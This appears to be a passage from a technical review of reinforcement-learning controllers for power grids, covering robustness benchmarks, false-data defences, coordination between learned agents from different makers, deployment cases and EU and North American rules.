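A team of agents can perform well under one condition and poorly under another. In one drone task, noisy readings made two drones drift around their targets, but they flew accurately once the noise ended. In another, the drones coped with extra obstacles but overshot the target when they restarted close to it.

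The study uses 13 disturbances. Six affect what the agents observe and six affect their actions, with errors ranging from random to worst-case. The study applies each type of error in two ways, slightly to all agents or more strongly to one. The last disturbance changes the environment, for example solar output or demand.

The team trained the agents without disturbances, then tested each set of agents once under normal conditions, 13 times for robustness and 13 times for resilience. Across 18 tasks, 34 versions of the training settings and five random seeds, this makes 82,620 experiments.

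### What good performance predicted

Agents that performed well under normal conditions also tended to be robust and resilient when disturbances were mild. This link weakened as disturbances reduced performance more, a strong trend with a correlation of 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience.

The robustness score approaches the normal score as the disturbance shrinks to nothing, so part of the link between them follows from their definitions. The link weakens as the disturbance grows. A utility that picks the controller with the best normal score gets some protection against small sensor errors, but much less against a severe fault.

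Robustness to one kind of disturbance was also a poor predictor of robustness to another. Agents that coped with faulty actions could still fail when their readings were wrong, and agents that coped with small errors affecting every agent could fail when a single agent had a large error.

The Beihang team calls these kinds of robustness uncorrelated, but its statistical tests show only that correlations were lower between different kinds of disturbance than within the same kind. The comparison between all agents and one agent also changes both the number of agents and the error limit, which was 0.2 for a single agent and 0.1 for a whole group.

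MADDPG was more robust to faulty actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust to faulty readings. MADDPG's advantage probably comes from the random noise it adds to its agents' actions throughout training. The team attributes the advantage of MAPPO and HAPPO to their central critics, but MADDPG has one too, so the cause remains unclear.

### What tuning achieved

In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing a single training setting had a larger effect than switching algorithms. With the best combination of settings for each task, normal performance rose by 52.60% on average, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. The same settings also raised the robustness of ERNIE, a method for training robust agents, by 65.83%.

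For individual settings, the team measures change as a share of the improvement that default training gives over untrained agents. If the 34.78% is on the same scale, it is about a third of that improvement.

This gain does not show that tuned agents cope better with unforeseen conditions. The team chose the best settings by adding up the three scores, so the choice already took the test disturbances into account. Early stopping, one of the recommended settings, similarly keeps the version of the agents that had the highest combined score during training. It raised robustness by 13.62%. An engineer can use both methods to prepare for known disturbances, but the benefit for unknown ones could be much smaller, since robustness carried over poorly between kinds of disturbance.

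### The voltage tasks

Twelve of the 18 tasks involve robots, so the averages may be a poor guide to solar inverters. The team separately plots how much tuning improved voltage control but does not give the numbers in the text. The appendices describe how two settings affected the voltage tasks.

Sharing one policy among all agents lowered all three scores on average. The voltage tasks fit this pattern because, according to the team, inverters at different points on a network need different behaviour. The exception was traffic control, where the agents are alike and sharing helped when combined with other good settings. The voltage finding supports Wang and colleagues' suspicion about their shared network, although Qu and colleagues got good results with a shared network on the two smaller grids.

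No discount factor γ was generally best across all tasks, but in tasks with short episodes, including voltage control, 0.9 and 0.95 worked better in combination with other settings than the usual 0.99. With three-minute steps, a reward one hour ahead counts 82% as much as an immediate one when γ is 0.99, but only 12% when γ is 0.9. A short horizon makes sense for voltage control because an inverter's setting now has little effect on the voltage an hour later.

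For the same reason, the resilience score probably provides little information about voltage control. In this simulator, each action replaces the inverter's previous setting and the program recalculates the voltages from scratch, so the agents have almost nothing to recover from once the readings are correct again. On a real grid, devices may have disconnected while the readings were wrong.

The environmental disturbance is also hard to interpret. The team ran 50 episodes with randomly chosen conditions and reported the worst result. Solar output varied between 0.7 and 1.3 times its normal level, which is realistic. But the upper voltage limit is also listed as ranging from 0.705 to 1.305 p.u., and the lower limit from 0.65 to 1.25 p.u. If the program draws the two independently, the upper limit falls below the lower one in about 41% of cases, and no controller could satisfy both.

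The list includes no changes to the lines or the grid's layout. The study also does not test what happens when a sensor stops reporting, or compare the agents with droop control under the same disturbances.

### Noisy readings and missing sensors

Bad readings also affect droop control. In the midday example from the first section, the inverter settles at 1.048 p.u. If its voltmeter reads 0.01 p.u. too low, it absorbs less reactive power and the voltage settles at 1.0505 p.u., just above the limit. An engineer can calculate this error in advance from the droop curve, but needs testing or formal verification to find out how a neural network with many inputs responds to a bad reading.

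Learned controllers with built-in stability have done well in such tests. Yuan and colleagues added errors of 0.5% and 1% to the voltage readings of their stable controllers. All the controllers remained robust, and those that shared more measurements kept more of their original performance.

Low-voltage grids usually have few sensors. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned controller on the layout of a real grid in northern Germany, with simulated future demand. The controller could observe and control only 10% of the buses. One program estimated from readings at those buses whether any limit was being broken. If so, a neural network reduced solar output, car charging or heat-pump use until the problem was solved.

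With an accurate grid model, the controller reduced the total size of violations by 98.9%, and noisy measurements hardly changed this. Errors in the model were more harmful. When trained on a grid with slightly wrong line data and tested on the correct one, the controller still removed most violations but did less well.

The model errors in this test were fairly mild. The researchers varied each line's properties independently, with a standard deviation of 5%, and such errors partly cancel along a feeder. Over 25 equal stretches of line, the typical error in the total is 1%. If the records instead understated every line's properties by 5%, the total would also be 5% too low.

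The test conditions also closely resembled the training conditions. The data cover one year in 15-minute steps, and Hoppe and colleagues used 60% of the steps for training. If they assigned the steps at random, about 84% of test steps had a training step right before or after them. A test on a different year would be more demanding.

A controller trained with few sensors has learned to work without the missing readings, which is different from coping with the loss of a reading it normally relies on. One way to limit the damage from such a loss is to make each agent depend on fewer sensors, as in *Distributed Reinforcement Learning using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation*, where each home battery uses its own household's meter. A fault in one meter then directly affects only one agent.

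*Actor-Identifier-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Model-Free Optimal Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) tests a learned controller on a simulated inverter-based system that loses data packets at random during operation. The controller restored the frequency to 50 Hz, while without it the frequency became unstable. This is encouraging, but a few lost packets are easier to handle than a sensor that sends no data for a day, and the test covers only one controller.

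### Changes to the grid's layout

Utilities rearrange feeders to restore supply after faults or to carry out maintenance. *Topology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems Optimal Dispatch* (Gao, Orfanoudakis and colleagues, 2026) tests how these changes affect a single learned controller that runs all the batteries on a grid. It compares an ordinary neural network with three graph neural networks, which receive the grid's layout as an input. Each controller's score is the money it saved as a share of what an optimiser saved with perfect knowledge of future prices and loads.

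| Trained on | Tested on | Share of the optimiser's saving |
|---|---|---|
| 34 buses | Same layout | 70–76% |
| 34 buses | Six rewired versions | About 75% in most cases, but as low as 54% |
| 69 buses | Same layout | 53–59% |
| 69 buses | Six rewired versions | About 55% in most cases |
| 69 buses | 34 buses | About 50%, and below zero for one controller |
| 34 buses | 69 buses | About 30% |

Rewiring usually did little harm, but the changes on the 34-bus grid were small, mostly moving a connection to a neighbouring bus. Even so, one graph neural network's savings fell from 73% to 56% and 54% in the two cases where two connections on the same branch changed. On the 69-bus grid, the graph neural networks kept voltage violations lower than the ordinary neural network did in every rewired version.

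Controllers performed badly when moved to a different feeder. Only those using graph neural networks could be moved, because the ordinary neural network needs a fixed number of inputs. Voltage violations increased in both directions of transfer, and with one controller electricity cost more than with no control. A utility would probably retrain a controller before using it on a different feeder. The result still matters because a feeder that grows or changes over the years will eventually stop resembling the one used in training. Gao and colleagues suggest training on many layouts or retraining briefly on the new one.

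### Steady-state simulators and real dynamics

Most voltage studies use simulators that calculate one steady state after another and leave out what happens in between. *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Multi-scale Voltage Dynamics Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the assumption behind this. Let x be the slow quantities on a grid, such as the settings of slow control devices, and y the fast ones. They follow equations of the form

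dx/dt = f(x, y) and ε dy/dt = g(x, y),

where ε is a small number. A steady-state simulator assumes that y always settles immediately, so it solves g(x, y) = 0 and tracks only x. But slow changes in x can gradually push the fast part of the system to a point where it no longer settles, or where no steady state exists. A simulator that assumes a stable steady state would miss the instability.

The 2021 benchmark uses three-minute steps, so it cannot show how learned agents would act during a cascade as fast as the Iberian blackout.

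Detailed simulators can be wrong as well. In *Learning-Based Augmentation and Adaptation for Grid Sim-to-Real Model Discrepancy*, Mukherjee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) note that operators' models have failed to reproduce some oscillations recorded on real grids. In their illustration with 20 simulated generators, the frequency returned to normal in about three seconds when damping and the links between generators were strong, but was still oscillating after eight seconds when both were weaker.

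The damping alone explains much of the difference. An oscillation in such a system shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−Dt/2M), where D is the damping and M is the inertia. With M = 1, about 5% of the oscillation remains after three seconds if D = 2, and about 37% remains after eight seconds if D = 0.25. If D is 2 in an operator's model but 0.25 in the real grid, a controller tuned on the model could keep reacting to swings that did not occur in its training.

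Mukherjee and colleagues propose keeping the operator's model and training a neural network on recorded disturbances to predict the model's errors. The corrected forecast is the model's prediction plus the predicted error. When the grid changes, engineers can update the network with a small amount of new data, while retraining it on some old data so that it stays accurate under earlier conditions.

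The model correction was tested on a 68-bus system, but the "real" grid was also a simulation and the test did not include a learned controller. A more accurate model would make training more realistic for such controllers. However, the correction is based on past disturbances, so it may be least reliable in the unusual events that matter most.

### Retraining against false measurements

If engineers can foresee a type of bad data, they can include it in training. In *Securing Cyber-Physical LFC Systems* (2026), Dini, Sheshyekani and Dagdougui tried this on the 39-bus system, a standard test grid with three control areas. One MADDPG agent in each area adjusts the generators to keep the grid's frequency steady. The researchers trained the agents for 1,000 episodes with correct data, then retrained them for 100 episodes with falsified measurements.

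Before retraining, random errors in two of the first area's measurements severely disturbed its frequency and affected the other two areas. The disturbance lasted several seconds after the errors stopped, because the agents also use a running total of past errors. This is a real case of slow recovery, unlike the resilience tests in the voltage simulator. After retraining, the agents kept the frequency acceptably steady even with errors in all three areas at once.

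The evidence is limited because the results appear only as plots and the test used random errors, which are easier to withstand than errors chosen to do harm. The researchers also did not test a conventional frequency controller under the same conditions. They warn that too much retraining, or too large an error in training, can worsen performance when the data are correct.

Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, studied the same defence for a single agent that controls voltage. Over 1,200 hourly steps, the agent had 650 voltage violations with correct readings, and 3,000 and 5,437 with two kinds of corrupted readings. The reward was higher with 5,437 violations than with 3,000, so an operator monitoring only the reward would have misjudged which case was worse. They report that an agent trained on corrupted readings kept voltages stable under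 attack.

Agents trained to respect safety constraints also remain vulnerable to corrupted observations, as Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) show in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

Detecting false data is another possible defence, but it also has trouble with unfamiliar conditions. In *Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Proactive False Data Injection Detection*, Chen, Nguyen and Hassanaly (2024) compared a detector trained on a prepared set of examples with one trained against a simulated attacker that kept changing its behaviour. Against that attacker, the first detector was right 36% to 61% of the time and the second 63% to 77%. On a simpler kind of false data, the first detector was better at every bus except one. Starting the second detector from the first one's training preserved much of the first one's skill. Retraining is therefore useful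 against known threats, but engineers have to test the retrained detector separately on each kind.

### Tests that would settle the question

The most direct test would be for an independent organiser to publish one set of disturbances for training and tuning, and hide another from the people who build the controllers. The hidden set should include kinds of disturbance missing from the published one, such as a voltmeter stuck at an old value, a line record whose errors all run in the same direction, or a feeder supplied from its other end. If the controllers that do best on the published set also do best on the hidden one, ordinary test results are a useful guide to performance in untested conditions.

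The organiser should also test droop control and feedback optimisation under the same conditions, since they can fail too. Each disturbance should increase in steps, because the Beihang results suggest that a controller's performance under normal conditions is a weaker guide to its performance under more severe disturbances. This would show how severe a disturbance must be before each controller does worse than the fixed rule. Builders can tune their controllers for the hidden conditions once these are public, so the next round needs new ones.

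Hardware trials would test whether simulation results hold on real equipment. Engineers can start by connecting equipment to a simulator that runs in real time. *SafePowerGraph-HIL* (2025) uses this setup to adapt a learned grid model, first trained on ordinary simulations, to data from the real-time simulator. The same setup could expose a learned controller to real communication delays and lost messages. The grid would still be simulated, however, so any errors in its equations would remain.

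Testing on a small physical feeder would remove that limitation. Researchers could repeat the Danish experiment that exposed OPF's model errors, using a team of learned agents, and publish the simulator's predicted voltages beforehand. They could then disconnect a sensor, switch off an inverter and change a cable, comparing the predicted and measured voltages each time. Repeating these steps with droop control would show whether the simulator's predictions are less accurate for learned agents than for a fixed rule.

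## Whether controllers that work alone work well together

Most of the learned teams described so far trained and ran together. On a real grid, different owners buy devices from different makers, and a regulator or grid operator might approve each device on its own. Separate approval is enough only if controllers that are safe alone stay safe together. The two decision trees that oscillated when they shared a bus show that controllers can fail this condition even on a single line.

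### Agents that trained together

Agents that trained together for a common goal should coordinate most easily, so if they fail, separately built controllers are unlikely to do better. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for such teams. Researchers at MIT, Inria, Northeastern University and other institutions built it with RTE, the French transmission operator. The agents act every five minutes in RTE's simulator, Grid2Op, to keep lines from overloading.

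| Substations | Lines | Generators | Loads | Agents (switching) | Longest episode | Sudden line failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 20 | 6 | 11 | 3 | 28 days | No |
| 36 | 59 | 22 | 37 | 4 | 28 days | Yes |
| 118 | 186 | 62 | 99 | 11 | 7 days | Yes |

Each agent controls a zone whose substations are strongly linked to one another and have few links to the outside. Operators draw control zones the same way. Agents can receive either the full state of the grid or only local readings, which cover their own zone and some of the data on lines to neighbouring zones.

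The benchmark has two kinds of task. In switching tasks, agents change the grid's layout by switching lines and busbar connections. A substation with n connections has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 busbar actions, so 7 connections give 63 and 17 give 65,535. In redispatch tasks, zone agents limit renewable output and run batteries, while one other agent adjusts the remaining generators across the whole grid.

An optional "idle heuristic" lets the agents act only when at least one line reaches a set share of its limit (90% in the tests). In redispatch tasks, it first reconnects any available line. The benchmark also has two versions with safety constraints. One forbids unmet demand and splitting the grid into separate parts, and the other caps the number of overloads and the disconnections they cause. A violation counts against all agents, whichever of them caused it.

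The researchers measured survival, the share of an episode that passes before a blackout, on two years of test data. In the table, QPLEX combines the agents' separate value estimates into one joint value, and MASAC is a multi-agent version of SAC with central critics. PPO is a single agent that observes the whole grid.

| Controller | Switching, 14 substations | Redispatch, 118 substations |
|---|---|---|
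| Doing nothing | 18% | 29% |
| Reconnecting lines by rule | | 34% |
| MAPPO | 79% | 58% |
| PPO | 38% | 67% |
| QPLEX | 4% | |
| MASAC | | 25% |
| MAPPO, no unmet demand or splitting | 19% | |
| MAPPO, capped overloads | 4% | |
| PPO, no unmet demand or splitting | 4% | |
| PPO, capped overloads | 1% | |

Dividing control among several agents did not in itself hurt performance. On the small switching task, three MAPPO agents survived twice as long as one agent with a full view. On the redispatch task, the single agent was still behind the team after 3 million training steps and overtook it after about 10 million.

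The safety constraints were much less useful here than in the voltage studies. Both constrained methods showed promise in limiting violations, but no version of either kept the grid running noticeably longer than taking no action did. The best versions tended to settle on a single layout change.

The results were worst for switching on the 118-substation grid, where MAPPO's survival during training stayed close to zero. Doing nothing kept that grid running for 29% of an episode in the redispatch test, so the agents' switching probably did harm. Marchesini and colleagues give four reasons for the failure:

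- Useful sequences of switching actions are extremely rare among so many possible ones.
- An action that relieves lines in one zone often overloads lines far away.
- Penalties for overloads arrive late and apply to everyone, so agents cannot tell which action was at fault.
- Early mistakes can put the grid in a state from which it cannot recover.

The second reason matters for approving controllers separately. Such an action would pass a test confined to one zone, because the overload appears in another zone. The problem did not occur on the 14-substation grid, so tests on a small grid could also miss it.

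Marchesini and colleagues conclude that current methods struggle with scale, coordination and safety. But poor coordination cannot fully explain these problems, because they cite earlier work in which a single agent with a full view of the 118-substation grid also failed at switching.

### Agents that propose and a coordinator that chooses

Another option is to let each agent make only a proposal. In February 2025, de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues (2025), in *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, tested a design with three steps:

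1. If every line is below 95% of its limit, nobody acts.
2. Otherwise, the agent for each region proposes a new layout for that region, or no change.
3. A coordinator compares the proposals with the state of the whole grid and carries out one of them.

In earlier designs, such as the one by van der Sar and colleagues, a coordinator first selects a substation and then gets an action from that substation's agent. De Mol and colleagues argue that such a coordinator has to predict what the agent will do.

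They compared several versions on a 14-substation grid with episodes of up to 28 days. In the harder test, a simulated opponent repeatedly disconnected one of four lines for four hours. "Simulation" in the table means trying every available action in the simulator and picking the one that leaves the lowest peak loading. The coordinator rule favours substations next to overloaded lines.

| Who proposes | Who chooses | Survival | Survival with line outages |
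|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (doing nothing) | | 19% | 4% |
| One learned agent for the whole grid | | 84% | 6% |
| Simulation for the whole grid | | 96% | 8% |
| Simulation in each region | Rule | 85% | 7% |
| Learned agents | Rule | 19% | Not tested |
| Simulation in each region | Learned coordinator | 97% | 11% |
| Learned agents | Learned coordinator | 93% | 14% |

The rule worked well with simulated proposals, and learned agents worked well with a learned coordinator, but learned agents under the rule did no better than leaving the grid alone. So a part's success in one team is little evidence that the same kind of part will work well in another. The results don't show what happens when someone swaps parts after training, because the researchers trained the agents afresh for each design.

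Some evidence also favours separate development. In the most successful design without outages, the regional controllers simulated their own options and only the coordinator learned. Separately built controllers can therefore work together if a coordinator has learned to choose among their proposals. However, the gain over plain simulation was small (97% against 96%), and MARL2Grid-TR does not include this kind of simulation among its baselines.

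With outages, even the best design lasted less than four of the 28 days. The ranking of designs under outages is uncertain because survival varied greatly between episodes and the table shows, for each design, only the training run that did best in validation. The team finished only two of ten training runs for the version with simulated proposals.

The two studies got different results with agents that act only when a line is near its limit. In MARL2Grid-TR, this restriction, called the idle heuristic, cut survival on the 14-substation switching task to about 20%. Marchesini and colleagues think this happened because the agents had fewer chances to practise coordinated changes. The agents of de Mol and colleagues also acted only when a line was near its limit, but they reached 93%. A coordinator may make up for the lost practice. But these agents also observed the whole grid, and the researchers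 reset it to its standard layout at night, so the comparison cannot show whether the coordinator made the difference.

A coordinator needs data from every region and the authority to reject proposals, and competing companies may be reluctant to provide either. Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues (2025), in *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, reduced what the lower-level agents need to observe. They gave each of 20 lines its own agent, and a shared graph neural network added information about nearby lines to each agent's readings. In ten test scenarios, the system survived 76% of the time on average, compared with 10% without the shared network and 8% when no action was taken. However, the learned manager that picks which agent acts still needs to observe the whole grid.

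Coordinating controllers by choosing one proposal every five minutes also suits switching better than voltage control. Fabrizio and colleagues explain that Grid2Op allows a change at only one substation per time step, because simultaneous changes could interact unpredictably. Voltage control on a feeder requires dozens of inverters to adjust at the same time.

### A game with more and more AI operators

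Without a coordinator, the outcome may depend on how many companies use AI. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the RAND Corporation, explore this with a simulated game. It contains no trained neural networks. Some players are generators that decide how much power to produce, and the others are load aggregators that decide how much demand to take on. Each player's payoff is its own benefit or cost, minus

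λ × |supply − demand|,

where λ is large enough that everyone cares about the balance of the whole grid. At each turn, the program selects one player at random. Unless a network fault has cut that player off, it chooses action a with a probability proportional to exp(T·u(a)), where u(a) is its payoff if the others stay as they are. A higher T makes the best action more likely.

Tapia and colleagues model four things that AI might improve:

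- **Choice:** AI operators consider every possible action, while the others consider only actions close to their current one.
- **Speed:** AI operators get more turns.
- **Reliability:** AI operators are half as likely to be cut off.
- **Accuracy:** AI operators have a higher T.

They tested one capability at a time, with between one and twelve AI operators of each type, and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 turns at each level. Only the wider choice of actions led to a worse equilibrium as adoption grew. With few AI operators, total welfare rose steadily towards its best value, near zero on the model's scale. When six or more generators and as many aggregators had AI, runs began to fall towards a stable but much worse state, with total welfare of about −4.5 million.

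Giving a player a wider choice of moves can do harm. Suppose the grid is in balance, each unit of imbalance carries a penalty of 1 for the player, and T is 1. A player that can move by only one unit can never cause an imbalance of more than one unit. If it can move by up to ten units in either direction, it has about a 1% chance per turn of making an error of five units or more. In the RAND game, such errors often went unrepaired because later players were of the wrong type, had reached their own limits or made further mistakes.

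Operators without AI stabilised the system because their errors were small enough for others to offset. But welfare was lower when every operator was cautious. It settled at about −970,000 when the researchers also restricted AI operators to nearby actions, compared with about −15,000 when a few operators could choose from a wider range of actions. In this model, AI operators helped when they were a minority but did harm when their share was larger.

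According to Tapia and colleagues, AI could undermine the grid in this way under three conditions: its possible actions are unconstrained, a significant proportion of operators use it, and there is some chance that it makes inefficient decisions. An approval test for a single product can check the first and third conditions but not the second, which depends on what everyone else installs. Limiting how far a setting can move in one step, as some of the provably stable voltage controllers do, would address the first condition.

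The result justifies testing real controllers at different levels of adoption, but it is weak evidence about what those tests would find. Tapia and colleagues studied one algorithm and warn that others may behave differently. They also could not fully reproduce the 2020 model they built on. Their version of the original game, in which every operator has the full choice of actions, drifted to the same bad equilibrium, so the drift may come from their implementation. The game has no overloaded lines or cascading failures. They also tested the capabilities separately, so the operators with the widest choice of actions were no more accurate than the rest, whereas real AI might improve both choice and accuracy.

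### Owners with different interests

Controllers can also work against one another even when each does what its owner wants. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) gives an example with two households that prefer to run an appliance at the same time. If both do so, demand pushes up the price and each pays $500. If one waits until the second half of the day, each pays $250 for energy, but the one that waits also bears inconvenience valued at $300. Waiting lowers the total cost from $1,000 to $800 but leaves the household that waits $50 worse off.

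Learned agents that each minimised their own household's costs had this problem. In simulations with six consumers, the highest cost was more than double what it was under central scheduling. No individual agent was faulty, so testing them one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

Perera and colleagues propose an extra training reward that an agent receives only when it has cooperated and both its own costs and the group's are below average. Their analysis suggests that the first households to adopt such agents would not be worse off, and that even partial adoption can reduce total cost. In some cases, however, the households that do not adopt them benefit most, which gives owners a reason to leave cooperation to their neighbours.

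### Mixed fleets

Learned controllers would share feeders for years with droop devices, inverters running at a fixed power factor and learned agents from other makers. The midday example from the first section shows what can go wrong if a second inverter, attached to a battery, joins the first at the far end of the line. Suppose the two train together and learn to absorb about 0.12 each whenever the sun is strong, which brings the voltage to 1.05 p.u.

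The owner then replaces the battery inverter. If the new one stays idle, the voltage rises to 1.053, although the remaining learned controller behaves exactly as it did when it passed its tests. If the new one follows the droop curve from the first section and has the same rating as the first inverter, it absorbs about 0.27, most of the total, and the voltage settles at 1.045. The droop device compensates for the learned controller because it responds to the measured voltage, whatever the cause.

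Machine-learning researchers call cooperation with unfamiliar partners zero-shot coordination. According to *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023), most recent advances came in games such as Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and Overcooked, a cooking game. One common method is to train agents with partners that are as varied as possible. An inverter maker could train its agents alongside many different droop curves and rival policies, but success in these games is little evidence that this would work on a feeder.

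Even controllers that follow fixed rules affect one another. Krishnan, Aftab and colleagues (2026), in *Impact Assessment of Heterogeneous Grid Support Functions in Smart Inverter Deployments*, ran a real-time simulation of a low-voltage network with two groups of five inverters. The first group always kept a fixed power factor. The second used one of three rules: a fixed power factor, droop control, or volt-watt control, which reduces solar output as voltage rises. When the grid voltage jumped to 1.2 p.u. for four seconds, the first group's power output dipped, but much less when the second group used volt-watt control.

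Which controllers worked best together depended on the type of line. In a high-reactance version of the network, droop control reduced the second group's voltage most, but it also delayed the first group's response. The same inverters with the same settings therefore behaved differently depending on the line and their neighbours' settings. Krishnan and colleagues say the effects of such mixtures are largely unexplored, and their study did not include learned controllers.

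The closest grid experiment with learned agents comes from research on cyberattacks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for DER Cyber-Attack Mitigation* (Roberts, Ngo and colleagues, 2020) studies learned agents as a defence for feeders with many solar inverters. Slides from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), where several of these researchers work, summarise tests on simulated feeders with 13 to 8,500 nodes. An attacker took over 10% to 50% of the solar systems and used them to cause oscillations or unbalanced voltages. The agents coped well as long as the attacker held less than half of the inverter capacity.

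This experiment used a mixed fleet with varying shares of hostile devices, and it suggests that learned agents can tolerate a good deal of bad behaviour around them. But it doesn't test what happens as the share of learned devices rises. An attacker's inverters are harder to work with than ordinary devices from another maker, but the agents trained specifically to counter attacks, whereas the makers of two commercial controllers might never have tested them together.

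Stability proofs partly avoid the problem. A maker can prove that its own inverter always responds in the right direction without knowing which other products are on the feeder. Yuan and colleagues note that this is the key property under local control. But how steep that response may be depends on the whole fleet.

### A test at rising shares

None of these studies tests learned controllers from different makers together on one feeder, so the main question remains open. A fairly simple experiment could answer it. Several teams would each train a controller for the same feeder without seeing the others' designs. An organiser would first test each one as the only learned controller among droop devices, as an approval body might. The organiser would then replace the droop devices step by step until none remained, using one maker's controllers in some runs and a mixture in others.

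The location of each controller matters as well as the number of each type. If each inverter can use either droop control or a controller from one of three makers, the six inverters on the 33-bus benchmark network can be set up in 4,096 ways, and a simulator could test them all. The 38 inverters on the 322-bus network allow about 8 × 10²² combinations, so the organiser would have to test a random sample and search separately for bad combinations.

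Computing time is a shrinking obstacle. Marchesini and colleagues needed about 120,000 processor hours for their experiments. *PowerZooJax* runs the simulation and the training on graphics processors, which is much faster. It also includes a market task in which five generating companies bid against one another, so the same software could test controllers with conflicting interests. For a smaller first project, JuliaHub's *Train an RL agent interacting with a stable grid* explains how to train a controller on a simulated grid that a conventional controller keeps stable.

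The organiser should record voltages at every bus and how hard each device works, because a learned controller might perform well only because neighbouring devices work harder. If violations never exceed those of an all-droop fleet, whatever the share or mixture of learned controllers, separate approval would be reasonable for that type of feeder. If violations rise once learned controllers pass a certain share, even when they all come from one maker, a utility could cap that share. If violations rise only in mixtures, makers would have to test their products together. Repeating the runs with a limit on how far each setting may move per step would also show whether the explanation from the RAND model holds for real controllers.

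## What should be shown before deployment

A maker could test its own controller thoroughly and still not know how it behaves alongside another maker's, so operators and regulators have to decide what evidence to demand and from whom. The main European and North American rules require testing, records and a way for people to intervene. None of the rules and guidance described below requires or recommends a proof of stability, or a test of many small devices acting together.

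### Where learned controllers are in use

Published studies give an incomplete picture, because a utility can install a controller without writing a paper about it. *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) describes one of the published cases closest to live control, a single learned agent on a server in a provincial control centre in eastern China. Every five minutes, the server receives a snapshot of the transmission grid from the centre's live data system. The agent proposes changes to equipment such as generators and capacitor banks, and a power-flow program checks each proposal against the present state of the grid. The agent's adjustments are added to those of the province's conventional voltage control, which runs all the time.

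The agent trained on about 6,000 snapshots and was tested on roughly 3,000 others. It brought every voltage back into range in at most two rounds of adjustments. A second version, also designed to save power, cut transmission losses by about 1%. A third kept the flow on five busy transmission corridors below 90% of their limits by adjusting 150 generators, none by more than 5%.

The power-flow program calculated these results from stored snapshots of real operating data. They are good evidence about the agent's proposals but much weaker evidence about what happens when equipment carries out those proposals. At five-minute intervals, the 9,000 snapshots also cover only about a month of operation. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* describes an earlier prototype in Jiangsu province that exchanged data with a control centre's system in the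 same way.

Staff at New England's grid operator helped test learned voltage control on a simulation of their grid. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, which calls practical deployment "nascent". They trained the agent with 20 line outages and tested it on ten new ones. It cleared the voltage violations in one round of adjustments in every test. This is encouraging evidence about unfamiliar outages, although the study compares learning algorithms only with one another.

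Shi and colleagues also found a fault that counting violations would miss. On a 200-bus test grid, an agent with no incentive to leave equipment alone moved all 17 transformer tap changers in 2,605 of 10,000 cases. The agent moved fewer of them when its reward included a bonus for each device left unchanged. Tap changers wear out with use, so an acceptance test should count adjustments as well as check voltages.

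Learned line switching appears to be further from use. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes the gap between simulated test grids and real ones as a significant challenge. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark designed with grid operators, reports that existing methods struggle with the hard physical limits of real systems.

Grid operators mostly want advice from AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning as a source of forecasts and recommendations for control-room staff. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 70% of grid operators used AI for asset management and planning, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as load forecasting. The operators were sceptical about relying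 on it for critical decisions.

Direct control is more common on the customer's side of the meter. RAND describes AI systems that have begun to adjust heating and cooling in commercial buildings, and others that shift household electricity use to cheaper hours. These systems affect the grid by changing demand but don't operate its equipment.

Language-model assistants need to be considered separately from learned controllers, because they answer questions and process documents, while a learned voltage controller turns measurements into settings. A survey of "AI" at utilities may count both, so it is weak evidence of how many learned controllers act on a grid.

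### What the rules require now

The EU AI Act of 2024 classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity. The maker of such a system must manage its risks, test it, document it and keep it accurate and robust. Users must be able to interpret its output, override it and stop the system in a safe state. For this category, makers assess their own compliance without an outside body.

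None of these duties applies yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the starting date for this group has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Under the 2024 text, a system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Inverters stay in service for many years, so this exemption could last a long time.

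It is also unclear whether a voltage controller is a safety component. The Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but are not necessary for it to function, such as water pressure monitors. A learned program that trips an inverter at dangerous voltages seems to fit this description, while one that adjusts reactive power to save energy fits less well. But the Act's definition also includes components whose failure endangers people or property, and sustained overvoltage can damage appliances, so the second program might still qualify.

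The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets binding reliability standards for the transmission grid. They require certified operators in control rooms and require generators to control voltage to the operator's schedule. US law excludes local distribution, so the standards do not cover a feeder of rooftop inverters. In July 2026, federal regulators ordered NERC to write mandatory standards for data centres, as Patel (2026) reports in *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards for Data Center and Other Computational Loads*. That order concerns the demand that computing places on the grid.

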